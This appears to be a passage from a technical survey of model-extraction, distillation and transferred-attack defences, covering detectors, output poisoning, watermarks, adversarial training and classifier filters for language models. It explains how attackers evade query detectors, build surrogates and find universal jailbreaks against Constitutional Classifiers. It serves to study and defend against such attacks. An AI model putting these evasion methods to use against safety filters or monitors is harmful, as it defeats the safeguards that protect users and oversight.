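*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared defences that work on a model's outputs and found that only removing the teacher's reasoning greatly reduced a student model's mathematics score, from 67.8% with no defence to 31.4%. The student's programming did not get worse. A finished program probably shows most of the method that produced it, whereas the answer to a maths problem may be a single number.

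An internal OpenAI study provides similar evidence. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes two student models that started from the same model and were trained on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and did worse when they had less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyber skill a student gains. That seems fair, but a student can clearly learn a good deal from the visible outputs alone.

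### Spotting the queries

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for extraction in the spacing of a customer's queries. For each new input $x_i$, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier input that got the same label. In simplified form,

$$d_i = \min_{j<i,\ \text{same label}} \|x_i - x_j\|_2.$$

Juuti's group observed that the distances from ordinary customers roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

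$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar d$ is their average and the $a_i$ are fixed constants. $W$ is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

Papernot's attack is easy for PRADA to detect because it makes each new image by moving the pixels of an old one by $\lambda$. If all 784 pixels of a digit move, the new image lies exactly $\lambda\sqrt{784} = 28\lambda$ from the old one. Hundreds of queries then sit at almost the same distance from a neighbour, so the distances form a spike instead of a bell curve. In the group's tests, PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm.

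An attacker who knows about PRADA's test can evade it by adding filler queries until the distances look ordinary, which costs money, or by sending natural photographs. Splitting the queries across many accounts is simpler, since PRADA examines one customer at a time. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That is an average of under six requests per account per day, and many must have looked like ordinary questions because they came from real users.

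Companies look for links between accounts. The signs include similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Some patterns are visible only in the combined traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it noticed that nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. It now bans some networks less than two hours after they start, KultureGeek reports. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and passes warning signs to other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

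Sharing warnings matters because no single company sees all the traffic. The US advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes campaigns that spread their requests across several cloud providers and resellers and switch automatically when one route is blocked. Some resellers strip out the information that would identify the user.

Extraction may also need fewer queries in future. Li, Yuan and colleagues, in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, direct their queries to where the surrogate is most uncertain, and report copying medical and financial knowledge better with significantly fewer queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, worry that efficient attacks could finish before a defence reacts. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, points out that a competitor can pay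 for access, keep valid accounts, stay within the rate limits and still extract what makes a model valuable, so some copying may break no technical rule.

Filters that check each request face a different difficulty because extraction attempts are rare among honest requests. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation filter below 0.1%. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1%, that 100 of every million requests are extraction attempts, and that the filter catches them all. It would also block about 1,000 honest requests, so only about one in eleven blocked requests would be an extraction attempt. The real share of requests that are extraction attempts isn't public and may be much higher.

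The filter has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages for its jailbreak filters, which may be built differently. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first classifier can wrongly flag more requests because the second clears most of them. If the first wrongly flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the filter blocks only 0.05% of honest requests.

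### Answers that mislead a student

A company can also leave its answers useful to a reader but make them bad training data. Prediction poisoning, from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), does this to a classifier's scores. Let $y$ be the honest list of class probabilities and $\tilde y$ the list that the company returns. The defence chooses $\tilde y$ to solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\|G^\top \tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|_2} \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \epsilon.$$

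$G$ has a row for each class and a column for each of the copy's weights, and each entry gives how fast the log-probability of that class changes with that weight. Training on the real probabilities $y$ would therefore move the copy's weights in the direction $G^\top y$. The objective equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between this direction and the one produced by the poisoned probabilities, so it is largest when the two directions are opposite. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the returned probabilities close to the real ones.

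If there are two classes, the target might give "A" a probability of 0.9 while the attacker's half-trained copy gives it 0.7. Training on the true probability would raise the copy's estimate. If the interface returns 0.6 instead, training lowers the estimate and makes the copy worse, even though the label is still "A".

The company can't compute $G$ because it doesn't have the attacker's copy. It has to use a stand-in network and hope that the effect carries over to the copy, just as attackers use surrogates and hope that their attacks carry over to the closed model. The defence also distorts the probabilities that customers rely on. An attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the labels, which the defence must leave mostly intact for the service to be useful.

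Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a related idea to text. It tilts the teacher's random draw of each token towards tokens that would harm a student:

$$\Pr(t) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log P_T(t \mid x) + \lambda\,\Delta(t)\Big), \qquad \Delta(t) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(t \mid x).$$

$P_T(t \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $t$ after the text $x$, and $\tau$ sets how random the draw is. $\theta$ stands for the weights of a proxy student, a small model that the company trains itself, and $\ell$ is the proxy's loss on tasks that the company doesn't want students to learn. Training on token $t$ moves the proxy's weights along the second gradient, so $\Delta(t)$ is how fast $\ell$ rises as a result. Computing a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the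 method instead compares each token's log-probability under two slightly different versions of the proxy.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the defence degrades the output for honest readers. For example, suppose two possible tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $\tau = 1$. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to produce the token it originally rated less probable. The effect of many such choices adds up over a long chain of reasoning.

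Distillers can also check the text they collect and discard any that they notice has been altered. The US advisory mentions quality checks designed to spot this kind of countermeasure. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes detectability into account in its antidistillation method for reasoning models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) instead describes rewriting the teacher's reasoning after it has been produced, to make it less useful for training or to plant a watermark.

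Jiang's comparison is discouraging for defences that alter a model's reasoning, at least as they stood in March 2026. Of the defences tested, only removing the reasoning seriously impaired the student model's mathematics. Altering the reasoning matters only when customers can see it or it leaks.

### Evidence of a copy

Text watermarking is the best-known method for helping a company show that a published model learned from its own. In the version by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret rule splits the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens before each token is generated, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up part of this preference. Sander and colleagues (2024) found that the preference is detectable in the student even when only a small part of the training text is watermarked.

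The test is a matter of counting. If the rule favours a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a model that has never seen the watermark should produce about $\gamma n$ favoured tokens out of $n$. For an observed count $s$, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{s - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a student that picks favoured tokens 56% of the time gives $z = 1.2$ over 100 tokens, which could easily be luck. Over 1,000 tokens, the same preference gives $z = 3.8$, which chance would produce less than once in ten thousand tests. The test has to leave out repeated phrases, which would count the same choice many times. A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text before training on it.

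Fingerprints need no change to the model's answers. The owner looks for inputs on which copies behave like the original and unrelated models don't. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) used adversarial examples for this, scoring each by

$$\text{(share of copies it fools)} \times \text{(1 − share of independent models it fools)}.$$

Researchers have found inputs that distinguish copied image classifiers from independently trained ones. However, a copy that shares its target's unusual mistakes is also a good surrogate for developing attacks on that target.

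According to Zhao and colleagues, some models' response patterns and stated identities are strikingly similar to those of another company's models. This alone is weak evidence of deliberate copying, since the web contains a lot of chatbot text that any developer might collect by accident.

Dataset inference, by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), relies on the original model's training data. A classifier's predictions tend to be more confident on its training examples than on new ones, and a copy retains some of that extra confidence. To detect it, the owner measures how far the suspect model's decision boundary lies from the owner's private training examples and from comparable new examples. Suppose the average distance is 1.2 for 50 training examples and 0.9 for 50 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The difference is three standard errors, which chance would produce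 about twice in a thousand tests. The 2021 paper reported more than 99% confidence in identifying copied image classifiers after revealing only 50 training examples. The method is harder to apply to language models because rival developers train on much of the same public text, so a suspect model's confidence on an example may come from its own training data rather than from copying.

A company that can prove copying may still lack a clear legal remedy. Tiwari reviews the options in American law. Copyright doesn't protect machine-written text. Contracts forbid training competing models on a company's outputs, but they bind only the customer who accepted the terms, not someone who bought the outputs second-hand. Trade secret law might help, since one appeals court held that using a bot to collect more public data than a person feasibly could might be improper. But no court has applied that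 reasoning to distillation, and LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that mass distillers mostly receive the same kind of output as legitimate users.

All of these methods also require access to the suspect model. A company that has distilled a rival's model usually releases the result, or at least sells access to it, but an attacker who made a surrogate to rehearse jailbreaks has no reason to share it.

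### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in late 2026, but their headline numbers measure different things. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data than before. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, that figure counts only the reasoning tokens extracted, which are now 10 to 100 times lower.

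On 20 November, OpenAI reported an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
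|---|---|---|
| Result | 90 to 99% lower | 54.0% to 0.2%, and 22.9% to 0.9% |
| What it counts | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | Test attacks that recovered hidden reasoning |
| Where | Real traffic on Anthropic's platform | An internal test with six attacker models |
| What it leaves out | Visible answers, and other providers | Visible answers, and how often real attackers succeed |

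Anthropic's figure has the advantage of coming from real traffic, but it includes only the extraction the company notices, so it would miss a distiller who has found an unknown route. Distillers may also have moved to other providers, as KultureGeek points out. Limits on moving reasoning between accounts, the filter, and faster bans all changed over the same period, and the total doesn't show which of them were effective. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

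OpenAI ran every attack in its test, so none could go unnoticed. The attackers also adapted to the model's responses, which makes the test harder than replaying a fixed list of attacks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the drop in the success rate to 0.2% would mean that an attacker needs about 500 tries for each success, up from about two. But the same average could also mean that one attack works every time and 499 others never do, and a real attacker would keep using the one that works. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of tighter rules in the interface.

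Neither company has published an outside audit of these numbers. They are good evidence that hidden reasoning is now much harder to extract through the routes the companies know about, but they don't measure how much a student model still learns from what remains visible.

### What the defences leave exposed

Surrogate attacks exploit the model's decision boundary between answering and refusing, which most of these defences don't protect. Hiding a model's reasoning conceals how it solves a problem, but an attacker can still see from the reply whether it answered or refused. Angell's student models became better surrogates by training on harmless answers, which a company would still provide even if it hid the reasoning perfectly.

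Companies also have less freedom to falsify refusals than any other part of a model's output. A company can't answer dangerous requests to corrupt a student model's training data, and refusing harmless ones for that purpose annoys customers. It could add some randomness to borderline decisions, but an attacker can average that out by repeating the request.

An attacker can locate a model's decision boundary quite precisely from labels alone, so rounding or withholding scores does not prevent it. If an image classifier labels one picture a cat and another a dog, the label changes somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

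Detection is easier when an attacker maps a language model's refusals directly, because the attacker has to send many prompts that look harmful, and misuse filters already screen for those. This screening doesn't help against Angell's method, which sends no such prompts.

A more general argument suggests that no interface can avoid this and stay useful. Suppose that an attacker has a list of $N$ candidate models, one of which gives the target's label on every input. The attacker queries the target on $m$ random inputs and crosses out every candidate that gets one of them wrong. A candidate that disagrees with the target on more than a share $\eta$ of inputs survives all $m$ queries with a probability of at most $(1-\eta)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\eta m}$. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\eta m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the attacker needs

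$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

queries. Even with $2^{1000}$ candidates, about 14,000 labels are enough to be 99% sure that every survivor agrees with the target on at least 95% of inputs.

Nobody could check $2^{1000}$ models one by one. Attackers can train a network instead, but that comes with no such guarantee, and their list of models may not contain a perfect match. The result also applies only to inputs like those in the queries, so it doesn't guarantee that the copy and the original agree on adversarial examples. Still, it shows that correct labels contain enough information to identify a model. The company can prevent this only by giving wrong answers, which its customers would also get, or by working out who is asking. CNAS makes the same point less formally about language models, saying that the responses reflect the original model's intelligence.

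### Raising the price

In the formula, the number of queries is inversely proportional to $\eta$, so a copy that disagrees on 1% of inputs takes five times as many queries as one that disagrees on 5%. A defence that raises the cost of each answer therefore still makes a close copy much more expensive. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain.

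Anthropic is trying to raise the cost of model extraction directly. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block, according to KultureGeek. Honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake may also have to pay. Anthropic loses revenue too, since it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

Faster bans raise the price too, because a distiller has to keep opening accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, each account managed nearly 700 exchanges on average. If the company could cut that to seven, the number of accounts needed would rise a hundredfold:

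| Purpose | Exchanges | Accounts at 700 exchanges each | Accounts at 7 exchanges each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a commercial model, as in the February disclosure | 16 million | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |
| Training a surrogate, as in Angell's experiments | 52,000 | about 75 | about 7,400 |

Millions of fraudulent accounts would be a serious obstacle even for a large company. A few thousand are fewer than some distillers have already used. Anthropic's reported reduction leads to a similar conclusion. If exchanges had fallen by 99%, the February total of 16 million would have shrunk to 160,000, which is still three times what Angell's group used for each student. (Anthropic counted reasoning tokens, so this is only a rough comparison.)

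The cost of extraction deters people who want to copy a company's product much more than it deters people who want a surrogate for attacks. For a simple classifier, an attacker needs even less data, and Papernot's group used only 800 labels to copy Amazon's digit classifier well enough to attack it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model as a surrogate avoids the cost of extraction entirely.

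## Defences against transferred attacks

An attacker who has prepared an altered image on a public model may need to send the target only one query. Fenaux and colleagues give this as their main reason for defending the model itself. An owner can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the weights secret and slow query attacks by limiting requests, but neither measure stops an attacker from sending one image prepared in advance.

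Failed attempts don't necessarily reveal the attacker either. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the best attack that made only small changes to images transferred to ordinary classifiers on 14.3% of them. An attacker who needs just one misclassified photograph could try ten unrelated ones, which would look like ordinary use to the model's owner. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.857^{10}$, or about 79%.

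### Watching for repeated probing

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that remembers what each account has sent. For every new image $x$, it computes the average distance to the $k$ most similar images in the account's history:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \|E(x) - E(x_j)\|_2.$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of those $k$ images. $E$ is a small neural network that maps similar-looking images to similar lists of numbers, so slightly rotating or shifting an image does not hide the resemblance. If $d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the owner closes the account and resets the history. The group set $k$ to 50 and chose a threshold at which 0.1% of ordinary images would cause an alarm.

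This works well against attacks that search by querying the target, because they submit long runs of nearly identical images. The Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries per adversarial example and set off 288 alarms. An attack that estimates gradients needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries, close to the maximum rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier images before it can make a comparison. When the group disguised the queries, for instance by changing their brightness, each attack still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

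Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline. They suggest combining it with a model trained to resist transferred attacks.

Later work found weaknesses even against query attacks. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. Blacklight compares fingerprints of images across all accounts and rejects any query that is too similar to an earlier one. It stopped every standard attack in the paper's tests. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an attacker can learn something from each rejection about what the detector treats as too similar. Using this information raised attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% against four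 detectors, including Blacklight. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* responds by also looking for patterns over time in the target's answers, which may be harder for an attacker to disguise than the images.

Like PRADA, detectors of this kind can hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate by Papernot's method. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes that method's queries as highly similar to one another. An attacker who downloads a surrogate instead does not send such a series of similar queries for the detectors to find.

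### Training on attacked images

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry's group wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

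The inner part finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. The developer approximates the inner part with projected gradient descent (PGD) and has to rerun it as the weights change.

Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, as a simple example shows. Suppose one coarse feature of an image is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but has the wrong sign on 10% of images. A hundred faint features are each +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, without exception. A model that adds up the faint features gets a total of 5 for every cat and −5 for every dog, so it is always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can reverse the sign of every total, which makes the model always wrong. The same attacker can only reduce the coarse feature from 1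 to 0.9, so a model that relies on it is right on 90% of images, attacked or not. Adversarial training pushes a model towards relying on the coarse feature.

Running many attack steps on every training image takes a lot of compute, so developers first tried using a single step on large datasets. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that this shortcut can fail while making the model look robust. The training loss is low if no small change fools the model, but it is also low if the loss surface near each image is so distorted that the gradient points in a useless direction. Inception v3, a standard image classifier, misclassified 26.6% of images after a single-step attack on its own weights when trained with this shortcut. Taking a small random step away from each image before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%.

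Gradients from another model don't have this distortion. Single-step attacks prepared on four other classifiers produced error rates of about 35 to 36% on the same model, so the surrogates gave better attack directions than the target's own weights. An owner who tested only with white-box single-step attacks would have overestimated how safe the model was.

To solve this, the group took some of the training attacks from other models whose weights stay fixed. The model being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each model misclassified. The last column gives that share under the most damaging of 20 attacks prepared on models not used in the training.

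| Model and training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on its own weights | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with attacks from two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
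| Inception ResNet v2, with attacks from two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the last model, the worst transferred attack added only about 7 percentage points to the ordinary error rate. But multi-step attacks using the model's own weights still worked, so the protection depends on keeping the weights private. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from future transferred attacks, if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The owner can't check that condition in advance, and researchers have since designed many attacks specifically to transfer.

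An attacker who can choose among attacks will care about a defence's worst-case accuracy, not its average, and a 2017 competition showed that the two could differ widely. The group's model came first of 70 in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy against the other competitors' attacks on a set of easy images. The group then released the weights, and most of the final entries built on them. The overall winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released model.

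### Training against public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has the weights of every public model for the task but cannot train a model or search by querying the target. They argue that such attacks are the easiest to mount and the hardest to stop with monitoring or secrecy.

One approach treats transferred attacks as a game. The attacker chooses a public surrogate and an attack algorithm, and the defender chooses a model. The defender's payoff is the model's accuracy on the attacked images, which the attacker tries to minimise. In the simpler version, the defender trains one model against each possible attack and picks among them at random. With four surrogates and PGD as the only algorithm, accuracy was 73.0% when both sides chose at random using their best probabilities.

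In the second version, the defender trains a single model against all the attacks:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}}), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the image altered by the $i$-th combination of surrogate and algorithm, and $\pi_i$ is that combination's weight. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for this version, but giving all four attacks equal weight produced a model with over 90% accuracy against each. The altered images don't depend on the weights of the model being trained, so the developer can prepare them once and reuse them. Across 50 rounds of training, this takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

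Training against every public model would still be expensive, so the group picked one from each of up to four kinds: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained model, and models trained to cope with blur and other corruption. They then tested the result against 264 attacks, made from 24 public surrogates and 11 algorithms, and reported the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage:

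| Dataset and measure | No defence | Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, worst transferred attack | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100, worst transferred attack | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, worst transferred attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

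The zero accuracy of undefended models under attack looks alarming next to the 14.3% attack success rate from Wang, Zheng and colleagues. The difference is most likely because an attacker with 24 surrogates to choose from can often find one similar to the target. The most damaging attack on the ImageNet version of PubDef used a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, ResNet-50.

PubDef held up well against surrogates it had not trained on, though it had seen only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy against those was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet, and against the strongest of all 264 it was 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower. Training with 8, 12 or 24 surrogates instead of four raised accuracy against attacks by only about one point and lowered it on unaltered images by about one point. But leaving out one kind of surrogate could matter much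 more, as accuracy fell by 31.7 points without the corruption-trained model. Attacks from the same kind of surrogate evidently have much more in common than attacks from different kinds.

All the unseen surrogates were still public models of familiar kinds. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker might get past the defence by training a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's own labels. An attacker could also train a separate copy of PubDef against the same public models and use it as the surrogate. Fenaux's results on defended surrogates suggest that this would work better. The threat model excludes both attackers, so the reported accuracy does not measure how well the defence resists either.

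PubDef's small loss of accuracy on unaltered images also depends on something else stopping query attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard query attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each query raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but reduced PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%. That is still higher than the adversarially trained model's 85.0% with noise, but most of PubDef's advantage on unaltered images is gone. An owner might use a stateful detector instead of noise, but Feng's group has shown how to evade the existing ones.

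### Diverse, random and purifying defences

Another approach is to combine several models that make different mistakes. If three models vote and an attack fools each on 30% of images independently, it fools at least two of them on

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

of images. If all three fail on the same images, voting leaves the rate at 30%. Voting also backfires against a strong attack. At 70% each, independent failures would give a combined rate of 78.4%.

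DVERGE and TRS train the members of such a group to have different weaknesses. In Sitawarin's tests on CIFAR-10, which combined both methods with adversarial training, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under the worst transferred attack and TRS kept 66.7%, compared with 68.8% for a single adversarially trained model. On the harder CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1%, compared with 32.8% for the single model and 50.8% for PubDef. Resistance to transfer depends on the members differing from the attacker's surrogate, and making them differ from one another doesn't ensure this.

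Hardened classifiers share some of their remaining weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same in a system that answers questions about pictures, where they changed only the component that processes the image. Attacks prepared on an ordinary version of this component worked on hardened versions at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks prepared on one hardened version worked on the others 6 to 12% of the time, compared with 13 to 14% for attacks that used the target's own weights. A company that uses one public hardening method may therefore be exposed to an attacker who downloads a model hardened with a different one.

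Purifiers clean an image by blurring it, compressing it, or adding noise and then removing it with an image-generating model. They work well against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. In the same study, images made by running PGD on an unprotected classifier fooled it every time, but only 6.0% succeeded when a purifier called DiffPure cleaned them first.

An adaptive attacker includes a purifier in the surrogate. If the purifier is random, the attacker averages the loss over several runs:

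$$J(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x';\omega_k)),\, y\big).$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate's purifier, $\omega_k$ is the randomness in run $k$, and $f$ is the classifier. Changes that work for only one random draw contribute little to the average, so the search favours changes that work for most draws. With five draws per step and a simplified purifier as the surrogate, the group's attack on DiffPure succeeded on 63.6% of images instead of 6.0%. Success rates against seven other purifiers ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, though the attacker already had the target's classifier in all these tests.

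Switching at random between purifiers does not solve the problem of adaptive attacks if the purifiers share weaknesses. Adaptive attacks succeeded at rates of 63.6%, 58.0%, 69.6% and 91.2% against four purifiers that had looked among the strongest against ordinary PGD. An owner who picked one of the four at random for each query would face an average success rate of 70.6%, compared with 58.0% from always using the best one.

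### Filters outside a language model

For language models, a company can add separate classifiers that read requests and replies and block harmful ones. Anthropic's researchers described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier reads each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

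In tests of an early version, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. A revised version lowered the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

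According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new version of the classifiers refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and adds about 1% to computing costs. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak.

Such filters should stop transferred jailbreaks in particular, because the attacker optimises the prompt to make an open model comply, which doesn't help it get past an unrelated classifier. The filter's developer also trains it for a different task and on different data, so it need not share the weaknesses that make language models comply. If a share $r$ of jailbreaks make the model comply and the filters miss a share $m$ of those, the attack succeeds at a rate of $r \times m$. In Anthropic's automated test, $r$ was 0.86 and $r \times m$ was 0.044, so the filters missed about one in twenty of the jailbreaks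 that made the model comply. A filter on the replies is especially hard to avoid, because the attacker needs a useful answer that the filter doesn't recognise as harmful.

A filter is itself a classifier with a decision boundary, so an attacker can add a surrogate of it to the search. Some companies publish filters that could serve as the surrogate, such as Llama Guard, which Meade's group used as a judge. A private filter's boundary may differ from a published one's because their developers forbid different things. An attacker could also train a surrogate on records of which requests the target blocks. A filter makes only one kind of decision, so it should be easier to copy than a whole chatbot, although sending many suspicious requests would attract attention.

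The successor's filter is also less separate from the language model, because its first stage reads the model's internal activations and so depends on how the model represents a request. If an open model represents requests in a similar way, an attacker could train a similar filter on it. Angell found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations, which makes this attack a reasonable concern but doesn't show that it would work.

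In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe an automated search that exploits a filter's boundary without a surrogate, learning only whether the filter flagged each attempt. The search found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It causes many flags, so they recommend monitoring patterns across requests as well as checking each one. Such monitoring follows the same reasoning as stateful detection and has the same gap. If an attacker could do most of the search on a good surrogate of the filter, the owner would see few of those flags.

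Anthropic's published figures are good evidence that filters make a language model much harder to jailbreak. They are only indirect evidence about transfer, because none of them separates jailbreaks prepared on a surrogate from other attacks.

### Whether to keep a defence secret

Since attackers do best when their surrogate matches the target's defences, Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much an owner gains by hiding whether its model is defended. In their game, the owner picks an ordinary or a defended model and the attacker picks an ordinary or a defended surrogate. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the target's error rates were:

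| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the owner keeps the choice secret, it can sometimes deploy an ordinary model to catch the attacker with the wrong surrogate. Let $q$ be the probability of an ordinary target. The owner's best $q$ makes both surrogates equally effective:

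$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore saves the owner 0.34 percentage points.

The other results are similarly small. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux's group takes this as support for a general conflict between transparency and security, but the effect in their game is so small that an owner would hardly notice it.

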